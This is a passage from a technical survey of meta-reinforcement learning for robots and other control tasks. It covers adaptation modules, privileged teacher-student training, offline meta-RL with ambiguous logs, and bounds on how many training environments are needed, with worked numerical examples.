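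The second phase trains the module to minimise ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is its estimate of z. As in the earlier method, the policy acts on the module's estimates during this phase, so the module learns to recover from its errors.

Kumar and colleagues compared the method with several others in simulation. The physical parameters changed about once every 100 steps and covered slightly wider ranges than in training.

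| Controller | Success rate | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, no inference | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Predicts the 17 parameters | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Searches for a good z using trial runs | 41.7% | 0.95 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Receives the true z | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

Inferring the encoding z closed about 80% of the gap in success rate between domain randomisation and a policy that received the true encoding. Predicting the physical parameters themselves led to a lower success rate than domain randomisation, which involves no inference, though the robot walked slightly further. Searching for z was too slow for an environment that kept changing.

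The same policy then controlled a real 12 kg robot without further training. It carried loads of up to 12 kg, twice the maximum in training, and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. When the robot slipped on the oil, two of the eight numbers changed and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. The robot also walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although it had never encountered stairs in training. To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues compared the full system on hardware with only the manufacturer's controller and their own policy without the adaptation module. The evidence that an encoding works better than domain randomisation or parameter prediction therefore comes from simulation.

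### Why an encoding can be easier to recover

Different sets of parameters can produce the same behavior. For example, when a robot swings a uniform bat horizontally about one end, the bat's resistance to turning is proportional to mass × length². A 2 kg bat of 0.6 m and a 0.5 kg bat of 1.2 m therefore respond identically to every torque (both give 0.72), so the robot cannot tell them apart by pushing them. If the two are equally common, a network that minimises squared error will predict their average, 1.25 kg and 0.9 m. But a bat with those values would give 1.01, about 40% more resistance than either real bat, and a policy that relied on the prediction would swing too hard.

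An encoding that holds only mass × length² has the same value for both bats, so the robot can recover it exactly. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee such an encoding, but it encourages one, because the policy gains nothing from information that doesn't change the best action. If the robot also had to know how far the bat reaches, the encoding would need to include the length, which the robot can't infer from the pushes.

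The encoding still depends on a list of parameters an engineer chose. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) argues that this makes such methods brittle when something outside the list changes. Its method uses no privileged information and learns an embedding from how the dynamics affect the outcomes of actions. It outperformed parameter-based methods in simulated tests with unmodelled changes. For assembly tasks, *CoRMA* (2026) keeps privileged training but trains its network to recover a short description of the contact between parts, such as whether they are starting to jam, instead. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) objects more broadly that these encoders learn correlations between histories and privileged values without learning to predict what the robot will do next.

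Both ẑ and a predicted θ are also single estimates. They don't include a measure of uncertainty, such as the standard deviations variBAD gives its policy, so the policy can't distinguish a confident estimate from a guess.

### SPARC: training in a single phase

With Rapid Motor Adaptation, engineers must decide when the first phase has produced a good enough policy, freeze it, and train the second phase against it. If they later improve the policy, they have to repeat the second phase. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) merged the two phases in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*. In their method, SPARC, an expert policy with access to the true parameters learns by reinforcement learning while a history network learns to match the expert's changing encoding. A second policy, which combines the history network with copies of the expert's other layers, collects the training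 data and is the one that engineers deploy.

The main tests used Gran Turismo 7, a detailed racing simulator with about 500 cars. Grooten and colleagues ranked the cars by how unusual their physical features were, trained on the most typical 80%, and tested on the remaining 100 or so, including a go-kart and a heavy pickup truck. The table gives the share of unseen cars that completed a lap, followed by the average lap time relative to the game's built-in driver. A car that never finished a lap is given a relative time of 2.

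| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2%, 1.064 | 81.9%, 1.175 | 100%, 0.956 |
| Observation and history | 92.6%, 1.083 | 86.7%, 1.120 | 99.3%, 0.955 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 97.1%, 1.056 | 78.0%, 1.300 | 100%, 0.967 |
| SPARC | 98.1%, 1.049 | 89.0%, 1.120 | 100%, 0.963 |
| True features of the car | 90.9%, 1.135 | 89.6%, 1.118 | 85.3%, 1.135 |

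Among the policies that didn't receive the car's true features, SPARC finished with the most cars overall. Its speed advantage was small. It tied with the plain history policy on the Nürburgring, and its lead over Rapid Motor Adaptation on Grand Valley was within the margins of error from three training runs. On the rallycross track, a policy with no memory was slightly faster than SPARC, so it is unclear whether a policy needs inference at all to handle randomised physics.

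The policy that received the true features was the fastest on all three tracks with familiar cars, but it did badly with unseen cars on two of the tracks. Yu and colleagues had similarly found that, with poles longer and heavier than any in training, their policy did much better with estimated parameters than with the true ones. A likely reason is that the true values are unfamiliar inputs to the policy, while an estimate may stay closer to values it has learned to use. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changing estimates let the robot switch between behaviors it already knew.

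In a more controlled test, Grooten and colleagues varied one car's engine power and mass by up to 25% in training and up to 50% in testing. Outside the training range, SPARC completed 99.9% of the settings, compared with 99.2% for Rapid Motor Adaptation and 98.8% for the policy without memory. Most of Rapid Motor Adaptation's failures occurred when the car was light and had a powerful engine.

The methods differed much more after an update changed the game's physics. On Grand Valley with unseen cars, SPARC's completion rate fell from 98% to 97%, while Rapid Motor Adaptation's fell from 95% to 82% and the memoryless policy's fell from 93% to 75%. This is SPARC's most impressive result because nobody designed the update as a test, but Grooten and colleagues report no margins of error for it.

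SPARC was also tested on three simulated robots in winds up to twice as strong as in training. On a two-legged runner, it scored 10,018, against 9,034 for Rapid Motor Adaptation and 5,725 for a policy without memory. On a walking robot, SPARC and the policy without memory were nearly equal (2,528 and 2,496), and on a hopping robot the plain history policy was slightly ahead of SPARC (1,367 against 1,348). None of these tests used a physical robot.

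### What a privileged teacher cannot teach

A policy that receives the true parameters does not need to learn to look for them, just as an expert in the rooms example does not need the map. The second phase of Rapid Motor Adaptation trains the estimator but not the policy, so the robot never learns to test its surroundings when its parameter estimates are uncertain. SPARC has the same limitation because its deployed policy copies the decision layers of an expert that receives the true parameters.

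*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) illustrates the problem with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the door without the tiger earns a reward of 1, and opening the other earns nothing. Listening first reveals where the tiger is but reduces the reward by 0.1. A student should therefore listen and earn 0.9. But a teacher who already knows where the tiger is never listens, so a student who imitates the teacher picks a door at random and earns 0.5 on average.

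Imitation can fail even when there is nothing to explore. Suppose listening is impossible, and the correct door gives a reward of 2 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. The teacher knows which door is correct and chooses each half the time. A student who copies those frequencies gets an average reward of 0.75, but one who always chooses the left door averages 1. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes the general result, in which the student learns the teacher's policy averaged over the hidden information.

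Humplik and colleagues' agent avoided this problem because only its belief network learned from privileged information. Its policy had to earn reward without that information, so it could learn to search.

Other methods change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) reduces the teacher's reward when its actions differ from the student's, which favors behavior that the student can imitate. Li and colleagues train the teacher and student together and, after each update, pull the teacher's policy back toward the student's. They prove that, in an idealized version, the student's updates amount to ordinary reinforcement learning. The student can therefore learn to gather information in principle, but it may face the usual difficulty that exploration doesn't increase reward until the agent can use what it finds.

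The limitation matters less for walking, where every step gives information about the ground, than for tasks where informative contact is rare. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) points out that a longer history helps only if it contains a measurement that distinguishes the possible causes.

In *Phys2Real* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a real robot arm pushes a T-shaped block with a weight at an unknown position. Before the first touch, the history contains no information about the weight, so the method asks GPT-5 to estimate the block's centre of mass from photographs and give its uncertainty. This estimate in effect serves as a prior. Ten networks also estimate the centre of mass from recent movements, and the spread of their estimates contributes to a measure of uncertainty. The robot averages the two estimates, weighting each by its precision, as PEARL does when it combines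 evidence from several transitions. For example, if the estimate from photographs is 5 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the estimate from movements is 2 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the combined estimate is 4.4 cm.

The method only works with explicit parameters, because GPT-5 can estimate a centre of mass but not a value in another network's learned encoding. With the weight at the bottom of the T, the robot succeeded in every trial, compared with 79% of trials with domain randomisation. With the weight at the top, it succeeded in 57%, compared with 23% with domain randomisation. Tests that removed parts of the method indicated that it needed both sources of information.

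### One policy for ten real quadrotors

The strongest real-robot result is *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025), in which a single policy flew ten different quadrotors. They weighed between 32 g and 2.4 kg and had different motors, propellers and control software. The policy is a recurrent network with 2,084 parameters, small enough to run on the smallest quadrotor's processor.

Eschmann and colleagues describe the problem as a Bayes-adaptive POMDP in which the quadrotor's physical parameters and motor speeds are hidden, and the parameters stay fixed for the episode. They first trained a recurrent policy directly on return, as in RL², but it showed no sign of converging. They then generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors and trained a separate teacher for each. A single student learned to predict the teachers' motor commands from its own history of observations and actions. As in the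 earlier methods, the student flew the simulated quadrotors itself for most of its training, so it learned what to do after its own mistakes. Training all the teachers took about 34 hours on one laptop, and training the student took another two.

The student never received the physical parameters or an encoding of them, but a linear formula could predict an aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio from the student's memory, accounting for 95% of the variation. This fits the argument about encodings, because the ratio determines how the aircraft responds, and many combinations of thrust and weight give the same ratio. Flying also suits a privileged teacher, because every motor command produces an acceleration that gives information about the aircraft.

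On a fast figure-eight course, the average tracking error was 0.20 m. The error for one of the small quadrotors was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a policy trained only for that quadrotor model. The student also recovered when Eschmann and colleagues switched it on in mid-air at 4.5 m/s, with no experience of the aircraft in its memory. It kept flying with mismatched propellers, which it had never encountered in training.

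On some aircraft the policy bobbed up and down, probably because the velocity measurements reached it late. In a simulator, it also held its height poorly on a quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, more than twice the training maximum of 5. Eschmann and colleagues expect a policy without memory to fly too cautiously, but their flight tests didn't include a memoryless policy trained on the whole range. They compared the student with policies trained for one quadrotor, so the tests don't measure how much of the success came from inference.

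Training on return can work on real robots too, but it takes far more resources. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated legged and wheeled robots. Their policy had no privileged teacher, and its memory covered many seconds and could extend across several attempts. In simulation, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. Policies trained for each robot scored 0.99, and a policy that received each robot's true body measurements but had a short memory scored 0.78.

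A real four-legged robot controlled by the policy fell on its first attempt to balance on its rear legs, but was walking steadily by the third. After the researchers cut off another robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 or 8 seconds before the policy switched to larger thigh swings that moved it forward. An estimator limited to the last half second of history could not have used those early failures. Training the policy took about 500 times as much computation as training a controller for one robot.

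## Can the inference be learned from recorded data alone?

Many problems have no good simulator in which an agent can try any action in any environment. A hospital, for example, can't let an agent experiment on patients, though it may have years of treatment records. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on such records and cannot act until training is over. When there are hidden parameters, the records are logs from several environments, each containing the states, actions and rewards of whoever was acting there. After training, the agent enters a new environment and has to infer the hidden parameter from its own experience.

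Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, adapted variBAD to this setting. Their logs were the full training histories of ordinary agents, each trained on a single environment. VariBAD's policy normally learns only from its own latest data, so they instead ran the encoder over every logged trajectory, attached the resulting belief to the state at each step, and trained a policy on these hyper-states with an off-policy algorithm. They proved that this is valid as long as the logs contain whole trajectories.

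In principle, the new agent can learn to search for a hidden goal even though the agents in the logs ended up going straight to theirs. But it needs an encoder that can tell the environments apart, and the logs may not contain enough evidence to train one.

### Two explanations for the same logs

In an invented example, an agent starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor. The goal is at one end and gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends there. The goal is on the left in environment A and on the right in environment B. The agent trained in A always walks left, and the agent trained in B always walks right.

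| | Reward at the left end | Reward at the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Log from environment A | 1 | No data |
| Log from environment B | No data | 1 |

The logs could come from two environments with one goal each, or from a single environment with a goal at both ends and two agents with different habits. Both explanations predict every reward in the logs, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. An encoder could also fit the logs by learning to output "A" whenever the agent walks left, but it would then identify the agent that collected the data rather than the environment.

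The mistake lowers the agent's reward in a new environment. The agent walks left, and the encoder infers from this that the goal is on the left. The encoder cannot interpret a reward of 0, because neither log contains a 0 at either end. An agent that stays on the left for a ten-step episode earns 10 or 0, for an average of 5. An agent that can interpret the 0 turns around and still earns 8, which raises the average to 9.

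Dorfman and colleagues call this problem MDP ambiguity. Logs from two environments are ambiguous if an agent behaving in two different ways could have produced both in a single environment. They proved that the logs are unambiguous if, for every pair of environments, both logs include some state and action for which the two environments produce different results. In the corridor, the environments differ only at the ends, and neither end appears in both logs.

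A hidden wind rarely causes this problem, because the wind affects every movement. A robot that has to insert a peg into a hole at an unknown position is more likely to face it. Medical records could also be ambiguous if doctors had prescribed each drug only to patients who respond to it, because the records would never show how other patients react.

### Relabelling the rewards

One remedy is to run every agent's policy in every environment, so that all the logs cover the same situations. This requires collecting new data, so Dorfman and colleagues recommend it only to people who haven't collected their data yet.

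Reward relabelling can resolve this ambiguity in existing logs. It takes a trajectory from environment A, recalculates the rewards with environment B's reward function, and adds the result to B's log. In the corridor example, B's log then contains a walk to the left end with a reward of 0. A single environment cannot give both 1 and 0 at the same place, so the logs can no longer be explained as coming from one environment. The encoder can now learn that a 0 on the left means the goal is on the right.

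Relabelling works only when the environments differ solely in their rewards and the reward functions of the training environments are known. These functions are often known because engineers usually write them. But relabelling cannot help when the hidden feature is a mass, a friction coefficient or a patient's physiology. For example, a log of how a light bat responded to a push doesn't show how a heavy bat would have responded to the same push.

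The results in seven families of environments matched the theory. Training without a remedy worked poorly when the agent had to search for a goal on a grid or a semicircle, or for the exit from a circular room. In the semicircle task, the encoder placed the goal at whichever point of the semicircle the agent reached first, which is the same mistake as in the corridor. The remedies made little difference when a robot had to run at an unknown speed or a point had to move through an unknown wind, because those logs already overlapped. (For the wind and the hidden exit, which change the dynamics, Dorfman and colleagues had to collect new data.)

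With relabelling, a simulated four-legged robot searched along the semicircle in its first episode and ran straight to the goal in its second, which none of the logged agents had learned to do. Its return depended heavily on where the logged agents had started. It was 172 when they had started from many different places, 103 when none had started on the semicircle, and 99 when all had started from one point. Dorfman and colleagues also tried CQL, an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, but it raised these returns only to 176, 117 and 112. The coverage of the logs therefore mattered much more than the choice of algorithm.

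### Encoders that ignore who collected the data

Even when the logs contain the necessary evidence, an encoder may rely on an easier clue. *Meta-DT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of agents that each walk towards their own goal. An encoder can tell their environments apart by where the agents went, without using the rewards, but it will then misidentify the environment when a new agent explores at random.

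They therefore train the encoder much as variBAD does, with decoders that predict the reward and next state from its embedding z. The right prediction for a given state and action depends on the environment, not on the policy that chose the action. The embedding then goes to a transformer that learns to reproduce the logged actions, given the return that followed them. If the agent has already spent a few episodes in the new environment, the transformer also receives the part of that experience that the decoders predicted worst, since it may contain information that z lacks.

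Meta-DT scored 369 in the first episode with a four-legged robot whose running direction was hidden, compared with 236 for the best competing method. Its lead was smaller when the physical parameters varied, at 342 to 330 for a hopping robot and 397 to 355 for a walking one. When Meta-DT had some earlier experience with the four-legged robot, it scored 412, and removing the embedding lowered that score to 290.

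Training the encoder through prediction makes it less likely to record who was acting, but can't supply evidence that is missing from the logs. In the corridor, a decoder that predicts a reward at both ends fits the logs perfectly without an embedding, which is why variBAD needed relabelling. Meta-DT learns from the actions of agents that each trained in one environment, so it has little opportunity to learn a search that none of them carried out.

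### Predicting several steps ahead

Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, argue that predicting one step may be too easy. A small difference in friction, for example, may hardly change the next state but add up over several steps. Their method encodes each state s as a vector x and predicts five steps ahead, using each prediction as the input to the next. Training minimises

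sum over h = 0 to 4 of γʰ × [‖predicted x − actual x‖² + (predicted r − actual r)²],

where x is the encoded state after step h and r is the reward at that step. All the predictions use the same embedding z, which is an average over transitions from one environment. The method never has to reconstruct the original state. A second loss pulls embeddings from the same environment together and pushes those from different environments apart. Some earlier methods used only a loss of this second kind, which an encoder can satisfy by recognising who collected the data.

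Nakhaei and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a policy's estimated value can be from its true value:

value error ≤ ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + γ × R_max × ε_P ÷ (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, ε_R is the error in predicted rewards, and ε_P is the error in predicted transitions. ε_R and ε_P are each the sum of three errors: one from encoding the state, one from modeling the dynamics, and an inference error from using z in place of the environment's true identity. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, an inference error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows a value error of 99, when the largest possible return is 100. The limit is too loose to predict performance, but it shows which errors to measure. Nakhaei and colleagues estimated all three with extra networks that received the environment's label, and found that the inference error was the largest in most experiments.

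The table shows average returns for first-episode adaptation in new, in-distribution environments.

| Robot and hidden parameter | Multi-step prediction | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, direction | 756 | 699 |
| Two-legged runner, speed | 706 | 557 |
| Robot finger, speed | 943 | 774 |
| Hopping robot, mass | 566 | 536 |
| Walking robot, friction | 578 | 522 |

As with Meta-DT, the biggest gains came when the reward varied. Predicting several steps ahead was not enough by itself, since a version that predicted the original states scored only 639 on the finger task. On the ML10 robot-arm tasks, the new method succeeded in 15% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks, compared with 5.5% for the best competitor. Its success rate on the training tasks also rose from 44% to 84%, so part of the improvement may come from giving the policy a better description of the state rather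 than from better inference.

These tests probably involved little ambiguity. Each log contained 1,000 trajectories that ranged from random to near-expert behavior, and the random ones likely covered similar situations in every environment.

### One environment with gaps in its data

Hidden parameters can matter even if all the data come from a single environment. A log rarely covers every action in every state, so several MDPs may fit the log but differ elsewhere. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) treats the true MDP as unknown. The problem is then a Bayes-adaptive MDP in which the agent's starting belief is based on the log, so the best policy generally needs memory.

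In one example, a room has four doors, and a picture shows which one is unlocked. The agent has trained on a limited set of pictures, so it sometimes misreads a new one. When it does, a policy without memory keeps trying the same locked door for the rest of the episode, while a policy that updates its belief tries another door.

Ghosh and colleagues' method, APE-V, trains several value functions on the same log, each standing for one plausible MDP, without modeling the MDPs themselves. The agent's belief is a set of weights on these functions, which the policy receives as input. After every transition, the agent multiplies each weight by exp(−error²), where the error is the difference between the value function's estimates of the return before and after the transition. If two functions start with equal weights and one has an error of 1 while the other has an error of 0, their weights change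 from 50% each to 27% and 73%.

After training on logs from 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new mazes, compared with 23% for a policy that avoided uncertain actions. With 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79% and 75%, and the margins of error overlapped. APE-V's gains were small on a standard set of simulated robots. Ghosh and colleagues think the logs for those robots leave little important uncertainty, so the agent has little to adapt to.

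### When to avoid unfamiliar actions

Most offline methods are conservative, meaning they penalise actions the log doesn't cover well. Many of them in effect choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across the plausible MDPs, while a Bayesian method chooses the one with the highest average return.

Suppose an agent controls a robot for 100 turns, and a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 each time. Another action, missing from the log, gives either 0.8 every time or 0.2 every time, with equal probability. A conservative agent keeps to the familiar action and earns 50. A Bayesian agent tries the other action once, then keeps using it if it is better and switches back if it is worse. It earns 80 in the first case and 49.7 in the second, for an average of about 65. Now suppose the unfamiliar action has a 70% chance of giving 0.8 every time and a 30% chance of breaking the robot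 on the first try, so that it earns nothing. Trying the action still earns 56 on average, so the Bayesian agent tries it, and 30% of the robots break. An owner who can't accept that risk should prefer the conservative agent.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bayesian approach to robots. Its method, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks on the same log to predict rewards and next states. Each simulated episode uses one of these networks throughout, and a recurrent policy learns from the return without being given the network's identity. This is much like training RL² in a learned simulator, with the choice of network as the hidden parameter.

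Without the penalty for unfamiliar actions, training can overestimate their returns. It calculates a return from a number of imagined rewards plus a guess about all later rewards, and that guess is often much too high for unfamiliar actions. With γ = 0.99, the guess has a weight of 95% after 5 imagined steps but only 8% after 256. NEUBAY therefore imagines long episodes, often of several hundred steps, and stops only when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. When Ni and colleagues lowered this threshold, NEUBAY's average score on 12 walking and running datasets fell from 80 to 23.

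They compared NEUBAY with a range of mostly conservative methods on 33 datasets.

| Recorded data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

A conservative method had the highest average on each of the four benchmarks, so these results don't favor the Bayesian approach overall. But they broadly fit the argument for it. Keeping a belief should help when the log lacks good actions and the agent has time to recover from a bad one. Conservatism should do better when the log contains good behavior, when a mistake is irreversible, or when the data are too narrow for the networks' disagreement to be reliable. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score from 54 to 106 on one narrow dataset for a hopping robot, but heavy penalties made it significantly worse on six of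 eight low-quality datasets.

The benchmark scores are weak evidence about adaptation. Removing NEUBAY's memory lowered its average score only from 80 to 76 on the 12 walking and running datasets, and raised it from 65 to 67 on a similar set of nine. Ni and colleagues also chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. This is common practice, but it means the results did not come from recorded data alone.

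Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an offline policy should be a starting point for further learning whenever the agent will keep interacting with its environment. It should use a memory of what has happened, try uncertain actions that might be good, and correct its mistakes. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary. They add that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves with experience, and propose scoring policies over several episodes in a range of environments, including some with conditions that differ from those in the recorded data.

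## How many training environments are needed?

A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal for a particular prior, but an agent rarely receives that prior. It usually has N environments drawn from it, such as the records of five patients or a thousand simulated aircraft, and meta-training maximizes the policy's average return over those N. This in effect replaces the true prior with one that assigns probability 1/N to each training environment and zero to every other environment. A policy that is Bayes-optimal for the sample can therefore do badly in a new environment.

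*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) gives an example similar to this one. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. In each environment, each action has its own fixed reward, a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that knows this and has plenty of turns should normally try both actions and keep to the better one. But suppose it trains on only 20 such environments. No two share a reward, so the agent can recognise each one after a single try. A reward of 0.4137 for the left action might mean environment 12, where the right action is better. In a new environment, the first reward matches none of those seen in training, and nothing in training determines what the agent does next. It could take the worse action for the rest of the episode and still have the highest possible score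 on all 20 training environments.

Tamar and colleagues asked how large N has to be to prevent this. They used costs, which the agent tries to keep low, instead of rewards. They measured the shortfall as regret, which here means the extra cost of a policy compared with the Bayes-optimal policy for the true prior. Their bounds, like the others below, assume that the new environment comes from the same prior as the training environments.

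### An upper limit from counting policies

The simplest bound comes from three steps:

1. Take one policy, fixed in advance. Its average cost over N random environments is probably close to its true average, just as a poll of N voters is probably close to the election result. The chance of a large gap falls exponentially with N.
2. Training doesn't fix a policy in advance. It picks the best scorer out of all possible policies, and with enough of them, some will score well by luck. To rule this out, the gap has to be small for every policy at once, so the chance of failure is multiplied by the number of policies.
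3. A policy with memory assigns an action to every possible history. With S states, A actions, C levels of cost and T steps, there are about (S × A × C)ᵀ histories, so the number of policies is A raised to that power.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that is best on the sample then satisfies

regret ≤ c_max × T × √(2 × log(2 × number of policies ÷ δ) ÷ N),

where c_max is the largest cost in one step. The logarithm removes one layer of exponential growth, but log(number of policies) is still (S × A × C)ᵀ × log A.

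Even for a tiny problem, the regret bound is small only with a very large number of training environments. With 5 states, 2 actions, 2 cost levels and 5 steps, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible histories. If the maximum cost per step is 1, lowering the bound to 1 takes roughly 110 million training environments. With fewer than about 4.4 million, the bound exceeds 5, which is the worst possible regret in this problem, so it is uninformative. Adding a sixth step raises the 110 million to about 3.2 billion.

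### Environments that spell out their names

A general guarantee requires this many environments, though most problems need far fewer. But Tamar and colleagues also constructed a family of environments for which the number of training environments must grow exponentially with T.

The family contains 2ᵀ equally likely environments, each named by a T-digit binary number. At every step the agent moves to a state marked 0 or 1, and with high probability the mark is the next digit of the environment's name. The agent's actions have no effect until the end, when it chooses between two actions, one with no penalty and the other with a penalty of 1. Which action carries the penalty depends on the name, with no pattern.

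An agent with the true prior in effect has a table that lists the right action for every name. It reads the name from its history, looks up the action and loses almost nothing. An agent trained on a sample has the same table with gaps. If it trains on 2ᵀ environments drawn at random, some come up several times, and about 37% never come up. When the agent later meets one of those, it can read the name but has no information about the right action, so it may as well guess. Its average loss across all environments is therefore about 0.18, out of a possible 1.

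With 20 steps, the problem has only 41 states, but a random sample of about a million environments misses about 386,000 of the possible ones. Drawing three times as many would reduce the missing share to 5%. The number of training environments therefore has to grow in proportion to 2ᵀ. Better inference would not help, since the agent already identifies its environment almost perfectly.

### Regularising the policy

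Regularisation, a common remedy for overfitting in supervised learning, adds a penalty to the training objective. Tamar and colleagues penalise the policy at each step by λ times the length of its vector of action probabilities. With two actions, that length is 1 if the policy picks one action with certainty and 0.71 if it picks each half the time. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from committing to an action unless doing so earns enough extra reward in the training environments to outweigh it.

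This helps because it makes training stable, meaning that removing one training environment hardly changes the resulting policy. An established theorem links stability to generalisation. If no single environment has much effect on the policy, the policy cannot have memorised any of them, and its training score is close to its true score.

The usual proof of stability needs a convex objective, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, and the cost of a policy in an MDP is not convex. Tamar and colleagues showed that a weaker property is enough. With the penalty, the training cost rises by at least λ × d² at a distance d from the best policy. Now remove one environment and train again, and let d be the distance between the old and new policies. The removed environment makes up only 1/N of the training cost, so by the original objective the new policy can be worse by at most β × d ÷ N, where β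 measures how sensitive the cost in one environment is to the policy. Putting the two together gives

λ × d² ≤ β × d ÷ N, so d ≤ β ÷ (λ × N).

More environments or a heavier penalty make the policy more stable. (This is the general form of the argument. In an MDP, distances also have to be weighted by how often the agent reaches each history.) The resulting bound is

regret ≤ 2λT + 2κ ÷ (λN) + (4κ ÷ λ + 3 × c_max × T) × √(log(1/δ) ÷ 2N),

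with κ = 2 × D² × c_max² × T² × A. The first term is the price of the penalty itself, and the rest shrinks as N grows.

The bound depends heavily on D, which limits how much more likely a history can be in one environment than in another under the same policy. If a history is possible in one environment but impossible in another, D is infinite and the bound is useless. The bound is therefore no help when a hidden goal gives a reward in one place and never anywhere else. Adding a little randomness to every transition makes D finite, but it can still be very large. In the problem with 5 states, 10% randomness allows one transition to be about 90 times as likely in one environment as in another, so over 5 steps D can reach 90⁵, or about 6 billion.

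The guarantee improves when the prior has more structure. If the environments differ only in a state that the agent can visit once, D stays at about 90 however long the episode is. For 5 steps, the simple bound from counting policies is still better than the regularised bound. For 20 steps, the regularised bound reaches 1 with about 10²⁰ environments, compared with almost 10²⁹ for the simple bound. Both numbers are too large to be useful in practice, but the number for the regularised bound no longer grows exponentially with episode length.

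Tamar and colleagues also removed the exponential growth for a prior with finitely many environments, as long as none is very rare. Their bound contains 1/P_min, where P_min is the probability of the rarest environment. In the family with binary names, P_min is 1/2ᵀ, so the bound again grows exponentially with T.

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) later showed in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* that a finite prior needs no penalty. Their bound for the unregularised policy grows only linearly with T and doesn't depend on the rarest environment. With 32 possible environments, 5 steps and costs up to 1, the bound falls to 1 after a little over 8,000 draws. The number of different environments is what matters in this case, and 8,000 draws include each of the 32 many times.

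### Filling the gaps between training environments

Rimon and colleagues' main idea is to correct the prior instead of the policy. They describe each environment by a vector θ of d numbers, estimate the distribution of θ from the sample, and then find the Bayes-optimal policy for that estimate.

They estimate the distribution of θ with kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on each training environment's θ and averages the bumps. If the training bats weigh 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 kg, the estimate also gives some probability to bats near 1 kg. Very narrow bumps reproduce the sample along with its gaps, and very wide ones blur real differences. The best width is in between, and it shrinks gradually as N grows.

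An error in the prior then translates directly into regret. Replacing the true density f with an estimate f̂ changes the expected cost of any policy by at most c_max × T × ‖f − f̂‖₁, where ‖f − f̂‖₁ is the total area between the two curves. The policy that is best for f̂ can look better than it is by that amount, and the true optimum can look worse by the same amount, so

regret ≤ 2 × c_max × T × ‖f − f̂‖₁.

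If the true density has no sudden jumps, the error of the estimate shrinks roughly as (log N ÷ N) to the power 1/(d + 2). The regret bound now grows only linearly with T, but the exponent depends on the dimension d. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 2^(d + 2) times as many environments:

| Family of environments | Dimension d | Factor by which N must grow to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
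| Goal somewhere on a semicircle | 1 | 8 |
| Bat of unknown length and mass | 2 | 16 |
| Simulated HIV patient | 22 | 17 million |
| 5 states, 2 actions, 2 costs, every probability unknown | 70 | 5 × 10²¹ |

The method therefore suits long episodes and few hidden parameters. Tamar and colleagues' regularised bound is better for short episodes when D is small.

Many families have a large number of parameters that vary together, so most of the variation lies along a few directions. For these, Rimon and colleagues compress θ to d′ numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, then estimate the density in the smaller space. The exponent then depends on d′ instead of d. But the bound gains a term for what the compression loses. This term grows with T², and part of it remains however many environments there are.

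The compressed version also assumes that a small change in θ only slightly changes the probabilities of next states and costs. A hidden goal with a sharp edge breaks this assumption, because moving the goal slightly can change the reward from 1 to 0 for an agent standing at the edge. Rimon and colleagues note that the bound can still hold if the expected cost of every policy changes smoothly with θ.

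### Training in dreamed environments

The theory requires the true θ of each training environment and an exact Bayes-optimal policy. Rimon and colleagues tested the idea without either by adding it to variBAD. They estimated the density of the encoder's embeddings from the end of each training episode, when the agent has learned as much as it will about its environment. They then drew new embeddings from this density and used variBAD's decoder to supply the rewards. They trained the policy in both these "dream environments" and the real ones.

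The agent had to search for a goal on a semicircle. It trained on a set of environments fixed at the start and was then tested on 50 others, whereas the original variBAD experiments drew new environments throughout training.

| Training environments | Result in new environments |
|---|---|
| 10 | Both versions failed to generalise |
| 20 | Higher return with dream environments |
| 30 | Higher return with dream environments |
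| 40 | Plain variBAD nearly optimal, no further gain |

The improvement was modest but consistent across 20 and 30 environments. Ten environments gave too few goals to estimate a density, and 40 left hardly any gaps to fill.

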